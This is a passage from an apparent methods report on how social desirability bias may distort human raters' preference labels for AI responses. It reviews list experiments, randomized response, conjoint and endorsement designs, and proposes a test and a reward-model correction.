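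Only about 5% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, and they may have differed from other voters. But this can't easily explain the differences between methods, because the researchers assigned people to methods at random. The Mississippi result is good evidence that indirect questions can reduce a large bias, but weaker evidence that randomized response is always the best way to reduce it.

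### Checks on individual answers

False answers in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, so Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed only studies with a record of what each person had done. When asked directly, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Across the topics reviewed, people who had done something embarrassing denied it far more often than other people falsely admitted to it, and the pattern reversed for admirable behaviour such as voting. Carelessness alone would not easily explain this asymmetry.

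The errors were much smaller where an honest answer carried little risk. In five decades of Norwegian election surveys, people's reports of whether they had voted matched official records 96% of the time. In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, 4.2% of telephone respondents falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of online respondents.

Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and the list did worse than the direct question in both. In the Ugandan study, the rate of false reports of tax evasion rose from 5% with a direct question to about 18% with a list, and the researchers blamed the increase on confusion. In a study of voting in Britain and New Zealand, some respondents seemed to give a plausible number without working through the list.

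Randomized response estimates have ranged from far too low to far too high when checked against the truth. Leslie John and colleagues found that the procedure can make a question seem more sensitive, which may lead people to protect themselves. In another study, more than 79% of respondents said they understood the procedure, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them fully anonymous. A practice round, like the one used in Mississippi, may reduce confusion but would do less to reduce distrust.

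Most of these studies concern punishable behaviour, such as fraud or tax evasion. But the list method's failures matter for opinions too, because they can create a gap even when nobody is concealing anything.

### Trust in government at 22% or 4%

Populace, an American think tank, surveyed private opinion in the United States in 2022 and 2024. In one comparison, 22% of people said they trusted the government when asked directly, while the estimate from a list experiment was 4%. The argument for the lower figure, as for indirect questions generally, is that people answer more honestly when nobody can see their answer.

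If 4% is correct, 18 of every 96 people who distrust the government (19%) claimed to trust it. That gap would be larger than the average for support of authoritarian regimes. It is also unclear which referent these people would have had in mind. Distrust of government is no secret in the United States, since 78% of respondents did not express trust when asked directly. Some people may feel that a good citizen ought to trust the government, but a list experiment would not remove that motive.

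The list may instead have lowered people's counts. The same two percentages are compatible with very different mixtures of concealment and counting errors:

| True share who trust the government | Distrustful people who falsely claim trust | Trusting people whose trust is missing from the count |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 19% | 0% |
| 10% | 13% | 60% |
| 15% | 8% | 73% |
| 22% | 0% | 82% |

The large gap in the last row may not come entirely from trusting people omitting the statement on purpose. The estimate would fall just as much if 18% of everyone who saw the long list had reported one item too few. Errors of a relevant size occur even on harmless topics. Aronow and colleagues found 0.70 instead of 1 for watching CNN, and the same proportional shortfall would turn a true 22% into about 15%, a drop equal to more than a third of the gap. People who give the same number whichever list they see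 would also lower the estimate, though people who give random numbers would raise it.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the survey was small. With 2,000 respondents, a list of average quality has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is less than half the gap.

Reversing the statement would help distinguish between the two explanations. A new group could see the same list with "I do not trust the government" as the sensitive item. If people had been concealing distrust and the list revealed it, the estimate should be about 96%. If the list had instead lowered counts by 0.18 on average, the estimate should be about 60%, and the shares for trust and distrust would add up to far less than 100%. People with no firm view would also lower that total somewhat, so the researchers should also test a harmless statement that is true of a known share of people, such as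 being born in the first three months of the year.

Without such a test, the 4% figure is weak evidence about how many Americans trust their government. Some over-reporting of trust is plausible, but the gap is large and people face no obvious penalty for admitting distrust, which suggests that the list itself produced much of the gap.

### Evidence from crowdworkers

Raters are more like workers on online task platforms than like voters in Mississippi. In *Social desirability bias and self-reports of motivation*, Antin and Shaw (2012) ran a list experiment with workers in the United States and India on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The experiment covered four reasons for doing the work: money, fun, killing time, and a sense of purpose.

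American workers appeared to over-report all four motives (money, fun, killing time and a sense of purpose), especially money. Indian workers greatly over-reported a sense of purpose and under-reported fun and killing time. Workers in the two countries may have had different ideas of which motives are respectable. If so, a developer with raters in several countries could make some groups' labels worse by applying a single correction to the whole pool.

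A problem with the list could also explain the American result. If adding a statement lowers people's counts, every motive will look over-reported, even if nobody is exaggerating it. The Indian result is evidence against a uniform drop, because two of the gaps went the other way. Random counts could still produce the Indian result if a sense of purpose was a common answer to the direct question and the other two motives were not, since random counts make common answers look rarer and rare ones look more common. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about the direction of misreporting among crowdworkers, but is not a reliable guide to its size.

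Sehgal and colleagues found a gap of about 3 points among Prolific workers. This may understate concealment, because workers who fear losing their account may not trust a list experiment any more than a direct question.

Raters can have good reason to be cautious. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that the supposedly anonymous worker codes on Mechanical Turk could reveal personal information, and an estimate that a postal code, date of birth and gender together can identify 87% of Americans. A rater who has filled in a demographic questionnaire may doubt a promise of anonymity even if nobody intends to break it.

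### A plausible range for online raters

No study has measured the gap between stated and private preferences for pairs of political responses. Survey evidence makes a gap of 0 to 5 percentage points plausible for most such pairs when raters work on a screen and believe that nobody will link their choices to them. The average gaps for prejudice are in this range, as are the rate of false voting claims in the Norwegian web survey and the shifts in Braghieri's experiments. The upper limit is not lower mainly because the intervals around the prejudice averages are wide.

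Gaps of 5 to 10 points are plausible where raters agree on which answer is safe and suspect that a reviewer can see their answers. Larger gaps would need specific evidence. In Mississippi, respondents overreported yes votes by about 11 points, but these were telephone interviews in counties selected for likely concealment. The 14-point average for authoritarian regimes came from places where the wrong answer can be dangerous. A rater whose income depends on one client also takes a risk, but the usual penalty is rejected work. The 11-point bias in the immigration example is therefore possible, but developers should not assume it by default.

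Even a small gap can matter when opinion is closely divided. If 45% of raters privately prefer response A, a 2-point shift toward A moves the fitted score difference from −0.20 to −0.12, so B still leads. A 5-point shift brings the difference to zero, and a 10-point shift brings it to 0.20, which puts A ahead by as much as B should have been. If 70% privately prefer A, a 5-point shift toward A raises its lead from 0.85 to 1.10 without changing which response wins.

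## Comparisons that hide the sensitive feature among others

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between options that differ in several ways at once, which obscures the reason for their choice. The choice itself stays visible, whereas randomized response and list experiments hide a person's answer. Conjoint experiments suit preference data because raters already choose between whole responses.

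### How a conjoint experiment works

Market researchers used conjoint experiments long before political scientists did. The method spread in political science after Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto published *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* in 2014. They wanted to identify which part of a complicated description influenced people, which ordinary survey experiments can't do.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether voters penalize candidates for their religion. The researcher lists features and their possible values, such as religion (Christian or Muslim), age (40 or 65), occupation (teacher or lawyer) and tax policy (raise or cut). A computer creates two candidates by drawing a value for each feature at random. The respondent sees the two candidates side by side, has to choose one, and then repeats this with new pairs.

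If 2,000 people each judge five pairs, they see 20,000 candidates, about half of them Muslim. Suppose they choose 46% of the Muslim candidates and 54% of the Christian ones. The effect of being Muslim is then

$$P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{Muslim}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{Christian}) = 0.46 - 0.54 = -0.08$$

or −8 percentage points. Political scientists call this the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes, taken over all the other features of both options. Because the computer draws each feature separately, the Muslim and Christian candidates have the same mix of ages, occupations and tax policies, apart from chance.

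An effect of −8 points could come from a few voters who reject every Muslim candidate or from many who lean slightly against them, so it doesn't mean that 8% of voters are prejudiced.

Conjoint experiments may reduce social desirability bias because each choice has several possible explanations. If someone rejects a Muslim candidate, an observer can't tell from that one choice whether the reason was religion or taxes. Respondents can also tell themselves that the reason was taxes, so the method might help with self-deception, which list experiments and randomized response do not address.

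### Does the cover make people more honest?

Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this claim by comparing two kinds of pairs. In the standard pairs, every feature varied at random. In the others, the two options differed only in the sensitive feature, so that feature was the obvious reason for any choice.

If people conceal their views less in the standard version, the sensitive feature's measured effect should differ between the two versions. But people also pay more attention to a feature when it is the only one that differs, which can change its measured effect even if everyone is honest. The researchers included a control condition to remove this difference in attention.

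Horiuchi and colleagues ran one study on environmental conservation and one on candidates for the US Congress. In both, they estimated that varying all the features reduced the bias by about two-thirds of the size of the sensitive feature's effect. If the feature changed the chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points, for example, the bias would fall by about 10 points. The two-thirds is a share of the feature's effect, not of the bias, so it doesn't show how much bias remained. They call the results exploratory because the results changed somewhat under different statistical models, and they ask for further tests.

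Dahl (2018), in *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, found no such benefit. Each of the 7,059 respondents across two studies saw one of three conjoint designs. The designs differed in how noticeable the sensitive features were and how easily respondents could justify a choice by pointing to something else. The design affected respondents' guesses about the purpose of the research but had no detectable effect on their preferences.

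Dahl's respondents may have had little to hide, or may not have cared who knew. If so, they would have answered honestly anyway, and hiding the sensitive feature among others couldn't help. Bischof, Allinger and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method to Capture Social Desirability*, found that some attempts to make online respondents feel observed don't convince them, while others convince them but don't change their answers, even on questions known to be affected by social desirability bias.

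Related evidence comes from factorial surveys, in which people judge descriptions with randomly varied features. In *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, Walzenbach (2019) asked 1,201 residents of Konstanz whether childcare fees were fair for various families, on a scale from −5 (unfairly low) to 5 (unfairly high). Each person judged up to five families. Half of the respondents saw families whose religion varied. The others saw only Christian families, only Muslim families or only families with no religion, so they had no contrast to alert them to religion as the sensitive feature.

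When religion varied, people rated the fees for Muslim families 0.07 points lower than those for families with no religion. When it stayed constant, the difference was 0.39 points, which means that people thought Muslim families should pay more. Greater honesty would produce a change in this direction, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.078). The change also came entirely from respondents with no religion, who wanted Christian families to pay more too. Walzenbach suggests that they may have thought religious families should use religious nurseries and leave public ones to everyone else. An earlier study of fair pay for men and women, by Auspurg and colleagues, compared the same two designs and found a difference in the opposite direction, but it could have been due to chance.

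Hiding a sensitive feature among others may help people answer honestly, but the question is not settled. Horiuchi and colleagues argue in their supplementary materials that earlier factorial surveys can't settle it for conjoint experiments. Their own comparison is the most direct test, but nobody has repeated it with the raters who supply AI preference data.

### Endorsement experiments

An endorsement experiment, like the one in the Mississippi referendum study, hides a sensitive subject inside a question about something else. Researchers ask all respondents how much they support a proposal, but first tell a random half that a certain group supports it. If support is lower in that half, people presumably dislike the group.

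Blair, Fair and colleagues used this method in Pakistan in 2009 for *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*, because direct questions about militant groups could endanger interviewers and respondents. Interviewers asked 6,000 adults about four policies: polio vaccination, reform of the colonial-era laws governing the tribal areas, redrawing the border with Afghanistan, and teaching maths and science in religious schools. Half of the respondents heard only the policies. The rest also heard that a militant group supported each policy, with four groups randomly matched to the four policies.

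On a scale from 0 to 100, average support without an endorsement was about 80.

| Group said to support the policy | Change in support (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Kashmiri militant groups | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Afghan Taliban | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Al-Qaeda | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sectarian militant groups | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The drop is clearest for the Afghan Taliban. On average across the four groups, an endorsement lowered support by about 2 points among poor respondents and hardly at all among middle-income ones. The drop was 3.6 points among the urban poor in districts with recent militant attacks. The researchers concluded that poor Pakistanis dislike militants more than the middle class does, contrary to the common view that poverty increases support for them.

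People were more willing to answer the endorsement questions than direct ones. When interviewers asked directly about the effect of a group's actions, 22% gave no answer about al-Qaeda and 6% gave none about the Kashmiri groups. The nonresponse rate for the endorsement questions ranged from 0.6% to 7.6%. Blair, Fair and colleagues acknowledge that a higher response rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers are more honest. The interviewer still names the group, so a respondent who privately likes the Taliban might lower their rating of a policy to look opposed to the group.

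The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. It is measured in points of support for a policy, so it doesn't give the share of people who dislike the group. A drop near zero could mean that people are indifferent to the group, that its supporters and opponents cancel out, or that opinions on the policy are too firm to move. The method needs policies that people have heard of but don't feel strongly about. Blair, Fair and colleagues say it would fail in the United States with an abortion ban, because opinions are too firm, and with an obscure mining regulation, because people wouldn't know enough to judge it.

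An endorsement may also change what people expect the policy to do. Someone who hears that al-Qaeda wants to redraw a border may start to suspect the plan, whatever they thought of al-Qaeda before. The drop in support alone also doesn't explain why people dislike a group. The researchers asked respondents what they thought the groups wanted and did. Poor people gave almost the same answers as everyone else, so different beliefs about the groups probably don't explain the difference by income.

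A developer could use the same design to find out whether raters mark a response down for mentioning a political group. The prompt could be about a city's recycling fee, which few people have firm views on. Every rater would compare the same two responses, but for a random half of the raters, one response would include a sentence saying that a particular party supports the fee. If that response won 60% of comparisons without the sentence and 54% with it, the sentence would have lowered its win rate by 6 percentage points. With 1,000 raters in each half, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4 points.

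The drop could come from dislike of the party, but raters might also think the sentence is irrelevant or want to look impartial. The method is a poor fit for the immigration pair, where opinions are firm.

### The cover that ordinary comparisons already provide

In ordinary rating work, two long responses to a political prompt differ in many ways. One might be longer and more formal, while the other takes a position and gets a date wrong. A rater who picks the one that takes a position can tell a reviewer that it was easier to read, and the reviewer can't prove otherwise.

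The same differences make the label hard for the developer to interpret. If responses that take a position also tend to be shorter, raters could be choosing them for their brevity.

Giving raters two responses that differ only in stance isolates the effect of stance, but it leaves no other difference that could explain a rater's choice. The immigration pair is close to this, since only B adds a conclusion. A developer who builds such pairs to measure political preferences more cleanly may make raters more guarded.

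### Varying stance, length, tone and sourcing separately

A conjoint design can keep the cover and still isolate stance. For the immigration prompt, the developer could write responses that vary in four features:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Reaches no conclusion | Concludes that a lower limit would be reasonable |
| Length | About 150 words | About 300 words |
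| Tone | Formal | Conversational |
| Sourcing | Names no sources | Names two sources |

These combine into 16 different responses. For each comparison, a computer draws two at random, and the rater picks the better one with the usual buttons. The two differ in stance about half the time. The computer should redraw the one in eight of those pairs that differ only in stance, as well as any pairs of identical responses. A fuller design would add responses that conclude against a lower limit, so that raters don't suspect the company of promoting one side.

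The simplest way to estimate the effect of stance is to take the pairs that differ in stance and count how often raters choose the response without a conclusion. Length, tone and sourcing favour each stance equally often, so their effects cancel out on average. Suppose raters choose the response without a conclusion in 56% of these pairs. When both responses have the same stance, each is chosen half the time on average. If half of all pairs are of this kind, responses without a conclusion are chosen in 53% of all their comparisons and those with one in 47%. The AMCE is the difference, 6 points, although the gap is 12 points when the two stances are compared directly.

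The developer can also estimate all four effects together by writing the Bradley-Terry score difference as a sum:

$$r(A) - r(B) = b_1 d_{\text{stance}} + b_2 d_{\text{length}} + b_3 d_{\text{tone}} + b_4 d_{\text{sourcing}}$$

Each d is 1 if only A has the version in the table's middle column, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if the responses match on that feature. Each b is how many points that version adds to a response's score. If b₁ is 0.24, a response without a conclusion beats an otherwise identical one with a conclusion 56% of the time.

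Every choice is still an ordinary preference label, unlike a count from a list experiment, so the developer can train a reward model on it directly.

The design depends on changing one feature without changing the others. A language model told to add sources may also make the tone more formal, so people other than the raters should check the responses first. The effect of stance may also depend on the other features. Suppose leaving out the conclusion gains 10 points when a response names no sources and loses 2 points when it names some. The average gain is 4 points if half of the responses name sources, but 0.4 points if 80% do. The developer should therefore use a mix of features close to that of the assistant's actual responses.

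### More cover, less precision

The more the other features matter to raters, the better they hide the role of stance and the harder that role is to measure. The table assumes that b₁ is 0.24 and that the other features together raise or lower the score difference by a fixed amount, equally often in each direction. The last two columns show how many pairs differing in stance, each from a separate rater, a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

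| Push from other features | Share choosing no conclusion | Pairs needed, counting choices only | Pairs needed, using the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 550 | 550 |
| 1 point | 54.7% | 880 | 700 |
| 2 points | 52.5% | 3,100 | 1,300 |

The full formula needs fewer pairs because it accounts for choices that length, tone or sourcing explain. The total number of comparisons is about twice as high because half of the random pairs don't differ in stance. Adding features usually increases the push, but also gives raters more to read and more reasons to skim.

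Careless choices weaken the measured effect further. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was random noise. If raters accidentally reverse 20% of their choices, an effect of 6 points looks like 3.6. A developer can estimate this rate by showing some pairs twice. If 20% of choices are reversed at random, raters would choose the same response both times in 68% of repeated pairs. The developer can then use the estimated rate to correct the measured effect for carelessness, but not for raters concealing their opinions.

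The other features also give raters better cover in some pairs than in others. A rater who wants to choose the response with a conclusion has a good excuse if it is also better sourced, but a weak one if it is worse in every other way.

A rater's opinion becomes easier to infer as they compare more pairs. Walzenbach notes that when a sensitive feature varies within one person's set of questions, researchers can estimate that person's bias if the set is large enough. Suppose that half of raters favour conclusions and choose them in 65% of the pairs that differ in stance, while the other half choose them in 35%. An observer who sees a rater choose the conclusion once can be 65% sure that the rater favours conclusions. If the rater chooses it in 13 of 20 such pairs, the observer can be about 98% sure.

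A developer can limit this by giving each rater only a few pairs that differ in stance. Or each rater could score single responses that all take the same stance, as in Walzenbach's more private design. No rater's scores would then reveal which stance they prefer, but the developer would need more raters to measure the difference and would get no direct comparisons of the two stances.

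## Designing a test for hidden opinions in ratings of model outputs

No published study appears to have used randomized response or a list experiment to find out what human raters privately think of model outputs. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments, but its respondents are language models. Privacy researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, have applied randomized response to labels that people had already given. The design below is therefore an untested illustration.

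In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly asked 7,434 Americans on Prolific for their position on four contested issues and had them rate one AI response on each. Some responses argued for one side. Others, which the researchers called balanced, gave each side a short paragraph and took no position. On average, the two sides' approval of balanced responses differed by less than 5%, and people's approval of them was less than 10% below their approval of responses that argued for their own side.

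The finding of a small loss is reliable only if participants answered honestly. Someone who wants an assistant to take their side may still claim to approve of a balanced response to look fair-minded. If such claims raised approval of balanced responses by 5 points, a true loss of 13 points would appear as 8. The study's consent form may not have reassured such a person. It listed participants' Prolific IDs among the data to be collected, but later said that "no identifying information is collected". The researchers also promised in the form to remove the IDs before sharing any data, so participants' answers were confidential at first and anonymous only in the released dataset.

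### Three ways to ask about one pair

The test could use a prompt on one of the study's 20 issues: "Should the government carry out mass deportations of immigrants living in the country illegally?" One response would be balanced and the other would argue for mass deportations. Some raters who prefer the one-sided response may not want a reviewer to know. The prompt should be neutral because Stray and colleagues found lower approval for responses to politically charged prompts, and a charged prompt would mix raters' views of the responses with their reaction to the user.

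A computer randomly assigns each rater to one of three arms:

- **Identified.** The rater compares pairs of responses with the usual buttons. The software stores an account identifier with every choice, and the instructions say that reviewers may read individual choices.
- **Anonymous.** The rater sees the same pairs and buttons, but the software stores no identifier. One sentence in the instructions says so.
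- **List.** The rater gets the same promise of anonymity and reports only a count.

If the survey promises workers anonymity, it has to be anonymous. On a platform such as Prolific, the survey can leave the worker's ID out of the answers and pay everyone who reaches the last page. The researchers then can't reject careless work or look up the demographic details that the platform stores under the ID. They can still set quotas at recruitment, like Stray and colleagues, who aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals.

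### Building a list from pairs of responses

Raters in the list arm read four harmless pairs of responses, each with a blue frame around one response. They count the pairs in which they prefer the framed response and enter the total. For a random half of these raters, the list also includes the deportation pair, with the frame around the balanced response.

| Prompt | Framed response | Expected share who prefer it |
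|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | The correct one | 95% |
| How do I get wine out of a carpet? | The one that leaves out the main step | 5% |
| Give me a pancake recipe | The shorter one | 50% |
| Plan a weekend in Rome | The longer one | 50% |
| Should the government carry out mass deportations? (half of the lists) | The balanced one | To be estimated |

Researchers can control how many people count each item by choosing which response to frame, which is harder with statements about people's lives. The egg and carpet pairs keep most counts away from the ends of the scale. The other two pairs make the counts vary less, because someone who likes short answers will tend to count the recipe but not the weekend plan. If that tendency were too strong, a total of two on the longer list would reveal a preference for the one-sided response.

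If the four preferences are unrelated, about 1% of raters will prefer none of the framed responses, and about 1% will prefer all four. These rates can be higher on real lists. Even on the lists that Sehgal and colleagues had piloted, about 5% of workers in the control condition counted every statement.

The responses also need to be short. The balanced responses in Stray and colleagues' study could run to 150 words, and with five pairs of that length, a rater would read 1,500 words before entering one number. At 60 words each, the total falls to 600. Raters should keep their tally on paper, because on-screen tick boxes could record individual choices, and raters would have reason to suspect that they did.

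Because both direct arms show all five pairs, the researchers can add up each rater's clicks on the four harmless pairs to get the count that the rater would have entered on the short list. If these totals average 2.0 in the anonymous arm but raters given the short list enter an average of 1.8, people are missing items when they count.

### What each comparison measures

Suppose 62% of raters in the identified arm choose the balanced response, 58% in the anonymous arm do, and the list estimate is 54%.

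| Comparison | Difference | What it measures if the test works | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified minus anonymous | 4 points | Concealment that stops when the software stores no identifier | Less careful choices without supervision |
| Anonymous minus list | 4 points | Concealment that continues despite the promise of anonymity | Counting errors |
| Identified minus list | 8 points | Both kinds of concealment together | Carelessness or counting errors |

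None of these comparisons detects self-deception, which affects all three arms alike.

Blair and colleagues set out further assumptions for treating the difference between a direct question and a list as sensitivity bias. The two groups must come from the same population, and people must be equally willing to answer both versions. Differences in wording and the order of the questions must not affect the answers. Random assignment and identical pairs largely satisfy the assumptions about population and wording.

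Willingness to answer is harder to equalize across arms because counting items on a list is tedious. If 5% of raters quit the direct arms and 15% quit the list arm, the raters who remain in each may differ in their opinions as well as their patience. The researchers should report how many people quit each arm. Asking raters a few background questions, including one about party, before assigning them to arms would help the researchers see whether the arms still had a similar political mix at the end.

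### Placebo pairs, repeated pairs and belief in anonymity

A second list replaces the sensitive pair with a placebo pair, about which raters have nothing to hide. The placebo might be two packing lists for a beach holiday, on which raters split about 60 to 40. The direct and list estimates should agree for this pair. If the list estimate is 6 points lower, the list method itself is probably undercounting, and it may have lowered the deportation estimate by a similar amount. Subtracting the placebo gap from the deportation gap would correct for this if the errors are the same size. It would also add the noise of a second experiment, so a sample large enough to detect a 10-point gap could then detect only a 14-point gap.

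Repeating the deportation pair near the end of the direct arms, with the two responses swapped, helps measure carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, but an anonymous study can't link one person's sessions. A repeat within a session is a weaker check because raters may remember their earlier choice, but it can still help explain a difference between the arms. If 90% of identified raters choose the same response both times but only 80% of anonymous raters do, less careful answers may account for some of the 4-point difference.

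In the list arm, the researchers can repeat a whole list. But they must not show one rater the same list both with and without the deportation pair, because the difference between the counts would reveal that rater's preference.

After the last pair, every rater answers a question such as "Could anyone connect your answers to your account?" Suppose 30% say no in the identified arm and 80% say no in the anonymous arm. If the anonymous setting made nobody more suspicious, it changed the belief of about half of the raters. If it also affected choices only by changing this belief, a 4-point difference in choices between the arms means an 8-point difference among those raters.

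The researchers should not drop the raters who doubted the promise. People who trust researchers may have different politics from people who don't, so removing the doubters from one arm would undo the random assignment.

### How many raters the test needs

The number of people in each of two arms of equal size is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (v_{\text{list}} + v_{\text{direct}})}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where the v's are the variance that one person contributes to each estimate. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With the averages that Blair and colleagues calculated from published lists, v_list is 3.35 when opinion is evenly divided, and v_direct is 0.25. Detecting a 10-point gap therefore takes about 2,800 people on the list and another 2,800 answering directly. A 5-point gap takes four times as many, or about 11,300 in each arm. Survey evidence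 suggests that gaps on most political pairs are 5 points or less when raters believe they are anonymous, so the larger sample is the more realistic requirement.

Existing studies are too small or too spread out to test for hidden opinions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 1,500 participants, and *PRISM-X* (2026) confirms that they came from Prolific. If half of them had judged one pair of responses directly and the other half had judged the same pair through a list experiment, the smallest gap the researchers could have detected would have been about 19 points. With Stray and colleagues' 7,434 participants, it would have been about 9 points. But PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not all judge the same pair. Stray and colleagues spread 29,736 evaluations over 1,600 responses, or about 19 for each. That breadth is useful for comparing models across many issues,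 but a test for hidden opinions needs thousands of judgements on the same pair.

The researchers can save money by assigning more people to the list arm than to each direct arm, since an extra person reduces the noise more in the list arm. To detect a 10-point gap, they could assign about 3,350 people to the list arm and 910 to each direct arm, for a total of about 5,200 instead of the 8,500 needed with equal arms. For a 5-point gap, the total would be about 20,700.

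Stray and colleagues paid $2.25 for a survey they expected to take ten minutes, then raised the payment to $3.00. At the higher rate, 20,700 people would cost about $62,000 before platform fees, or about an eighth of the $500,000 that a small contract for preference data might cost. Recruiting that many people may be harder than paying them. Sehgal and colleagues' study put Prolific's active pool in the United States at about 102,000 workers, so the test would need a fifth of them. Conservatives are particularly scarce. Stray and colleagues filled their quotas of liberals and moderates within a few days but had to relaunch the survey for conservatives at the higher rate.

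### Framing either response

A forced comparison allows a cheaper list, because everyone who does not prefer the balanced response must prefer the other one. The researchers can put the deportation pair on every list, frame the balanced response for half of the raters, and frame the one-sided response for the rest. If w is the average harmless count and s is the share who prefer the balanced response, the two groups' average counts should be w + s and w + (1 − s). Subtracting one from the other removes w and leaves 2s − 1, so

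$$\hat{s} = \frac{1 + \text{mean count with the balanced response framed} - \text{mean count with the other framed}}{2}$$

With averages of 2.54 and 2.46, the estimate is 54%. Every rater now provides information about the sensitive pair, and dividing the difference by two also halves its sampling error. If the count of harmless items has a variance of 0.75, as in the average published list, each rater contributes a variance of about 1.0 instead of 3.35.

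| List | People per arm for a 10-point gap | People per arm for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the lists include the sensitive pair | 2,800 | 11,300 |
| Double list | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| All lists include it, with the frame on either response | 1,000 | 3,900 |

This version also cancels some errors. If raters miss one item in every ten lists, regardless of which response has the frame, both averages fall by 0.1 and the estimate doesn't change. The estimate also stays the same if the frame makes either response look more attractive by the same amount. Raters who give random counts still pull the estimate toward 50%.

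The researchers should keep a smaller group that sees only the harmless pairs, because without one they can't detect errors that cancel out. They can use that group's average to estimate separately the share of raters who prefer each response, and the two shares should add up to 100%. A total of 80% would mean that raters were missing one item in every ten lists, and would cast doubt on the assumption that they missed equally many under both framings.

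### Raters who let a chatbot answer

A rater who pastes pairs of outputs into a chatbot and enters its answer provides no evidence about their own opinion. To measure how often workers do something like this, Sehgal and colleagues matched 408 donated ChatGPT histories to records of 712,930 Prolific submissions by the same people. They found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions.

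In 55% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT supplied subjective content such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations. About 53% involved answers from a restricted set, such as choices and ratings, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check. The 1.0% estimate may be too low because the study covered only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

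If chatbots produced 1% of the answers in every arm, the results would change by less than a point. The effect would be larger if raters used chatbots mainly to avoid the tedious count. Suppose 10% of the list arm did so, compared with 1% of the identified arm. If the chatbots always preferred the balanced response, the list estimate would rise from 54% to about 59%, and the 8-point gap would shrink to about 4. If they always preferred the one-sided response, the gap would grow to about 13. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer tasks, which is another reason to keep the list short.

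Pairs with an obvious answer would not catch raters who use a chatbot, because the chatbot would get them right. Banning AI may not deter these raters either. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 in which workers had used AI against the study's instructions, and the workers were paid for all of them.

Screening before the study is more promising because 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies. The platform could do this before random assignment, so the survey would not need to store an identifier. The software could also record whether anyone copied text from the page. Even without names, a higher rate of copying in the list arm would be a sign that the arms are no longer comparable.

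### From a group estimate to a corrected reward model

Suppose the developer has trained a reward model on identified comparisons, in which 62% chose the balanced response, and accepts the list estimate of 54%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference for the pair should change by

$$\log\frac{0.54}{0.46} - \log\frac{0.62}{0.38} = 0.16 - 0.49 = -0.33$$

The developer can subtract 0.33 from the balanced response's score whenever the reward model compares it with the one-sided response. The reward model's prediction for the group then matches the list estimate.

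The correction is also uncertain. With 3,350 people on the standard list, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 48% to 60%. The corrected score difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.41, so the developer can't be sure that most raters privately prefer the balanced response.

To apply the correction to other pairs, the developer has to assume something about how the gap changes when opinion is less evenly divided. The developer could assume the same change in score, the same gap in percentage points, or the same rate of concealment. All three fit the deportation result, in which 17% of those who privately prefer the one-sided response report preferring the other, but they give different corrections for other pairs.

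| Reported share for the balanced response | Same change in score | Same gap in points | Same rate of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 90% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| 30% | 24% | 22% | 15% |

A test on one pair can't show which column is right, or that the gap on deportation applies to abortion or gun control, where raters may think a different answer is safe. The developer would have to repeat the test on several pairs before applying one correction to a whole category of prompts.

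A single correction also assumes that the gap is the same for all raters. The 8-point average could come from a 16-point gap in half of the pool and no gap in the other half. If 54% of the honest half prefer the balanced response, subtracting 0.33 would lower the prediction for them to 46%. A reward model for that group would then rank the one-sided response higher, even though most of the group prefer the balanced one.

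### A bias that all raters share

A developer might hope to avoid the test by estimating bias from the preference data alone. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, explain why this can't work for a bias that all raters share. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, trains an assistant directly on preferences but allows for each rater's bias. The developer names an attribute of the responses, such as being balanced. The method then estimates how much each rater k favours that attribute for reasons other than quality:

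$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and θ_k is the rater's bias. If A is the balanced response, a score difference of 0.16 and a shared bias of 0.33 add up to 0.49, which gives a 62% chance of choosing A. A score difference of 0.49 with no bias gives the same 62%, so collecting more labels would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the score difference from the bias.

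Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. Adding any constant to the score of every response with the attribute, and subtracting it from every rater's θ, does not change the probability of any choice. The labels do determine the differences between raters' θs. If one rater chooses A 70% of the time and another 60% on the same kind of pair, their θs differ by 0.44. Determining these differences for all raters requires a chain linking them, in which each rater and the next have both judged at least one comparison where only one response had the attribute.

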